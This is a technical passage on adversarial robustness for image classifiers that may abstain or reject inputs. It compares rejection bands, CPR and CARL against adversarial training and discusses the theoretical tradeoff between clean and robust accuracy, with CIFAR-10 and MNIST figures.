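The first 2/255 of the band adds 5 clean errors and prevents 20 adversarial ones. Widening it from 4/255 to 6/255 adds 15 clean errors and prevents only 10 adversarial ones, which is worthwhile only if an adversarial error is more than 1.5 times as bad as a clean one.

Let p(r) be the density of signed margins at r, and let λ be the weight on adversarial errors. Widening the band slightly is worthwhile when λp(ε − g) > p(g). With no band, g = 0 and the condition becomes λp(ε) > p(0), which compares the weighted density of inputs at distance ε from the boundary with the density right next to it. Robust training tends to push inputs away from the boundary, which makes a small first band more likely to be worthwhile.

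In this example, R(f, 0) equals the larger of the two errors in each row, so it falls from 60 to 25 as the band widens to 4/255, then climbs back to 60.

### Laidlaw and Feizi's measurements

On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and Feizi estimated the signed margins by attacking an adversarially trained network at several radii. A normal distribution with mean 7.6/255 and standard deviation 10.4/255 fit the small positive margins well. The table compares the errors this distribution implies with those they measured at ε = 8/255, in percent.

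| Band width g | Clean error, from the curve | Clean error, measured | Adversarial error, upper limit | Adversarial error, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.1 | 22.9 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| 4/255 | 36.4 | 37.1 | 36.4 | 29.2 |
| 8/255 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 23.1 | 11.7 |

The clean errors match closely. For wide bands, the measured adversarial errors are well below the limit, perhaps because many of the wrong regions are too thin to contain an accepted point. The attack may also have been too weak. Laidlaw and Feizi attacked the band with 100 steps of PGD and used their six attacks designed for abstention only on CARL, which trains a network to abstain.

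The widest band cuts adversarial error the most, from 50.9% to 11.7%, but it also fails on 50.3% of clean images. Its R(f, 0) is therefore at least 50.3%, almost the same as the 50.9% without a band. The band of 4/255 is the better choice by R(f, 0).

CARL gives a different kind of evidence because it trains a new network instead of adding a rule to an existing one. On MNIST, ordinary adversarial training gave 98.4% clean accuracy and an adversarial error of 8.0%. One CARL network had the same clean accuracy and an adversarial error of 3.8%. Another improved on both measures, with 99.2% clean accuracy and an adversarial error of 6.7%.

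The gains on CIFAR-10 were much smaller. The CARL network closest to ordinary adversarial training had 76.6% clean accuracy and 49.3% adversarial error, compared with 77.1% and 50.9% for ordinary adversarial training. Another CARL network improved on the 4/255 band by 1.5 points in clean accuracy and 1 point in adversarial error. CARL was also tested against the harder attacks, so these comparisons may understate its advantage. None of these figures covers an inner radius.

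### A tradeoff that follows from a fixed boundary

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, proved that enlarging the region where a two-class classifier abstains always raises its clean error and lowers its adversarial error. This holds for any region, whether or not it lies near the decision boundary. They conclude that abstention can improve robustness only by worsening clean performance.

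The proof only has to consider the newly added region, because the classifier behaves as before everywhere else:

- Clean inputs there that the classifier got right become rejections, which count as errors. Those it got wrong were errors already. Clean error therefore goes up.
- Perturbed inputs there that the classifier got wrong become rejections, which don't count as errors. Adversarial error therefore goes down.

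The result follows from keeping the boundary fixed and penalising rejections only on clean inputs, provided the new region contains some clean inputs that the classifier gets right. If a rejection rule could pick out a region that only perturbed inputs reach, it would improve robustness without reducing clean accuracy.

The theorem doesn't compare abstention with moving the boundary. Al Makdah and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier with a different boundary and no reject option might achieve the same two errors, and they leave the comparison to future work.

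One of their examples is simple enough to make that comparison. Two equally likely classes produce positive numbers with densities 1.5e^(−1.5x) and 0.5e^(−0.5x), and an attack changes these to 1.2e^(−1.2x) and 0.7e^(−0.7x). The boundary with the lowest clean error, at about 1.10, gives an error of 30.8% on clean data and 40.2% under attack. Moving the boundary barely helps, since no classifier that always answers can get below 40.2% under attack.

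Rejecting every number between 0.9 and 1.3 raises the clean error to 36.9% and lowers the share of accepted mistakes under attack to 33.9%, which is lower than any boundary can achieve without abstention. But if rejections under attack also count as errors, the total is 46.9%, which is worse than always answering.

Al Makdah and colleagues trained four classifiers on MNIST under different limits on how fast their outputs could change. For all four, raising the confidence threshold for answering increased clean error and reduced adversarial error. With no threshold, the classifier with the loosest limit had the lowest clean error and the highest adversarial error, and the one with the tightest limit had the reverse. Retraining with a tighter limit and abstaining more often therefore both reduced adversarial error at the expense of clean error, but the experiment was not designed to find out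 which gave the better tradeoff.

### What CPR costs on clean images

The 2023 experiments show more clearly what a reject option does to a fixed model. Chen and colleagues report clean accuracy only for the images that the classifier accepts, so it must be multiplied by the share accepted to give a percentage of all images. For TRADES with CPR on CIFAR-10, that gives 86.30% × 90.43% = 78.0%. The table shows percentages of all images, with ε = 8/255.

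| Model | Clean, accepted and correct | Robust accuracy with detection (α = 0) | Robust accuracy at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.8 | 47.6 | 47.6 |
| Adversarial training with CPR | 80.5 | 56.7 | at most 44.4 |
| TRADES | 82.1 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| TRADES with CPR | 78.0 | 57.1 | at most 45.9 |

CPR lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points and raised robust accuracy with detection by 8 or 9 points. Some loss of clean accuracy is almost unavoidable because CPR can reject a right answer but cannot correct a wrong one. Confidence thresholds lowered clean accuracy by about as much or more, to 78.8% for plain adversarial training and 78.3% for TRADES, and raised robust accuracy with detection far less, to 50.0% in both cases.

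The improvement remains even when rejecting a slightly perturbed input counts as an error. TRADES with CPR still had a robust accuracy of 57.1% at α = 0.2, where this rule applies within a radius of 1.6/255. At α = 1, however, both models did worse than without CPR. The reject option therefore eases the conflict for a car that can hand control to its driver after a large perturbation, but worsens it for an app store that must keep attackers from forcing rejections with perturbations of any size.

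Clean accuracy counts a rejection as a mistake, which may overstate the harm of rejecting. CPR rejected 9.6% of the clean images given to the TRADES model. Without CPR, the model would have labelled some of these correctly (4.1% of all clean images) and the rest incorrectly (5.5%). So even with no adversary, CPR lowers the average loss per image if a rejection is less than about 57% as bad as a mistake. If a mistake has a loss of 1, the average loss on clean images would fall from 0.179 to 0.143 for the clinic whose referrals are a fifth as bad as a wrong diagnosis.

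### How accuracy on accepted inputs can mislead

Adding CPR to the TRADES model raised its accuracy on accepted clean images from 82.1% to 86.3%. For plain adversarial training, the same measure rose from 84.8% to 89.1%. Accuracy rose only because the models answered on fewer images, and both gave fewer correct answers than before. These figures therefore don't show that CPR improved clean accuracy and robustness together.

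The effect can be much larger. One of Laidlaw and Feizi's CARL networks labelled 68.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, abstained on 30.0% and got 1.8% wrong. Its accuracy on the images it accepted was therefore about 97%, compared with 77.1% for the network that always answered, but it labelled 9 fewer images in every 100 correctly.

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes a common remedy, plotting the error rate against the rejection rate as the threshold changes. Chen and colleagues take the harmonic mean of accuracy on accepted images and the acceptance rate. When they added CPR, this mean fell from 90.2% to 88.3% for TRADES and from 91.8% to 89.7% for plain adversarial training. However, the share of all clean images that the classifier accepts and labels correctly is easier to interpret when judging the tradeoff.

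### Comparing rejection with retraining

A developer willing to lose 4 points of clean accuracy could also use stronger adversarial training. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) gives an idea of how much robustness that would add. In its CIFAR-10 results for ReBAT, an adversarial training method, switching to perturbations of up to 10/255 partway through training reduced clean accuracy from 82.1% to 77.6%. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 50.7% to 50.9%.

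CPR gained over 8 points for a similar loss of clean accuracy. This is encouraging for rejection, but the models differ, and ReBAT's figures count only correct answers, while CPR's also count rejections.

Other kinds of retraining work better. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists extra unlabelled data among the methods that improve the tradeoff itself rather than exchange one kind of accuracy for the other. The leading RobustBench model never rejects an input, yet it beats TRADES with CPR by more than 15 points on both clean and robust accuracy. A developer who has the resources for such a model would gain far more from it than from adding CPR to a small network.

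Chen and colleagues also did not run the experiment that would best separate the effect of rejection from the effect of training. In theory, the best classifier with a reject option does only as well as the best classifier without one does at the smaller radius (1 + α)ε/2, which is 4/255 here when α = 0. But they trained their base models for the full 8/255 and compared each one only with and without CPR.

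A fair test would train the same network for both radii and measure all four combinations. For α = 0, the comparison would look like this, with the known figures for TRADES.

| Training radius | Without rejection | With CPR |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 82.1% clean, 48.7% robust at 8/255 | 78.0% clean, 57.1% robust with detection at 8/255 |
| 4/255 | not measured | not measured |

Training for a smaller radius usually reduces clean accuracy less, so a network trained for 4/255 starts with an advantage. If it also had higher robust accuracy with detection once CPR was added, training for the full radius would be a poor choice for a classifier that may reject. The test should also measure the network without rejection at 4/255, to see whether CPR comes close to what is theoretically possible. The training radius needs to be controlled because changing it alone can change clean accuracy by as much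 as CPR does, as the ReBAT figures show.

The developer should choose the width of the band separately for each network. A band of 1.4/255, which suited the networks trained for 8/255, may be too narrow for one trained for 4/255. Plotting clean accuracy against robust accuracy for a range of widths would avoid the need to pick a single width.

The nearest substitute is Tramèr's comparison of a certified classifier with a certified detector at twice the radius. The two had almost the same robust accuracy, as the theory predicts, but they were different models from different teams, and certification adds its own limits.

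### Whether rejection can remove the conflict

Tramèr's reduction turns a detector into an always-answering classifier at half the radius. It preserves clean accuracy because the new classifier gives the same answer as the detector whenever the detector accepts. Any combination of clean and robust accuracy that a detector achieves can therefore be matched by an always-answering classifier at half the radius. The reverse conversion does not preserve clean accuracy, because a detector that rejects everything within ε/2 of a classifier's boundary has a clean accuracy equal to the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2.

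The conflict Tsipras and colleagues proved therefore also applies to classifiers that may reject. If high clean accuracy rules out robustness at ε for every ordinary classifier, it also rules out robustness with detection at 2ε. Tramèr's paper gives the new radius as ε/2, but this appears to be a slip, since the theorem gives 2ε. With an inner radius, the extended reduction shows that the conflict occurs at an outer radius of 2ε/(1 + α), or 1.6ε when α = 1/4.

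The example with 10,000 weak features shows this. Suppose a classifier uses the sign of their average but rejects an input when the average is within ε/2 of zero. The table gives robust accuracy in percent. For the classifier with this rejection band, the figure is robust accuracy with detection, which here equals the share of clean inputs that it accepts and labels correctly.

| Radius ε | Weak features, always answers | Weak features, band of ε/2 | Strong feature, always answers |
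|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 84.1 | 97.7 | 90 |
| 0.04 | 15.9 | 84.1 | 90 |
| 0.06 | 0.1 | 50.0 | 90 |

At 0.02, the classifier with a band is more robust than either of the others, and its clean accuracy is only about 2 points below the maximum of 99.9%. At 0.04, its robust accuracy is the same as the always-answering version's at 0.02. By 0.06, it is much worse than just using the strong feature.

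A better rejection rule wouldn't change the outcome at radius 0.06. An adversary with half that radius, 0.03, can shift the mean of every weak feature to zero for both classes, leaving only the strong feature to distinguish them. No classifier can then exceed 90% robust accuracy at 0.03, so by Tramèr's reduction no detector can exceed 90% robust accuracy with detection at 0.06.

### How much of the conflict is inherent

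These examples show that the conflict is unavoidable for some tasks, but classifying ordinary images may not be one of them. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, argue that much of the conflict can disappear when classifiers are flexible enough. They build on Nakkiran's suggestion that accuracy is lost because classifiers are too simple. Nakkiran proved a severe tradeoff for one task, but only for linear classifiers.

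Their theorem, from October 2026, covers two classes and allows a decision boundary of any shape. It bounds the distance between the classifier with the lowest standard robust error at radius ε and the Bayes classifier, which picks the more probable class at every point and so has the highest possible clean accuracy. Within any bounded region, this distance is at most a constant times √ε if the Bayes boundary has corners, and at most a constant times ε if it is smooth. The theorem assumes that one class becomes clearly more probable than the other farther from the boundary.

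This distance is geometric, not a difference in error rates. But if the two classifiers disagree only near the Bayes boundary, where the classes are almost equally likely, either answer is nearly as good as the other. For small ε, robustness should then reduce clean accuracy only slightly, which leaves little for a reject option to recover.

The theorem doesn't contradict the one by Tsipras and colleagues, because its constants depend on the data and may be large. For smooth boundaries, the constant is proportional to the number of input values, d, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite training sets, but the number of examples it requires grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^(1.5d). For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, that is more than 10^6,900 images. Real networks may need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

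With realistic amounts of data, the conflict may be concentrated in the hardest examples. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses a simple model in which a feature of strength η points to the right class and an adversary can reduce it by ε. For hard inputs, η is smaller than ε, so the attack makes the feature point to the wrong class. In this model, adding hard examples to the training set raises clean accuracy on hard test inputs but lowers robust accuracy on them.

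A classifier that rejected hard inputs could avoid mistakes on them under attack without giving up accuracy on easier ones. However, it would lose the correct answers it could have given on unaltered hard inputs. CPR makes a similar trade-off on CIFAR-10 when it rejects 4.1% of clean images that the TRADES model would have labelled correctly.
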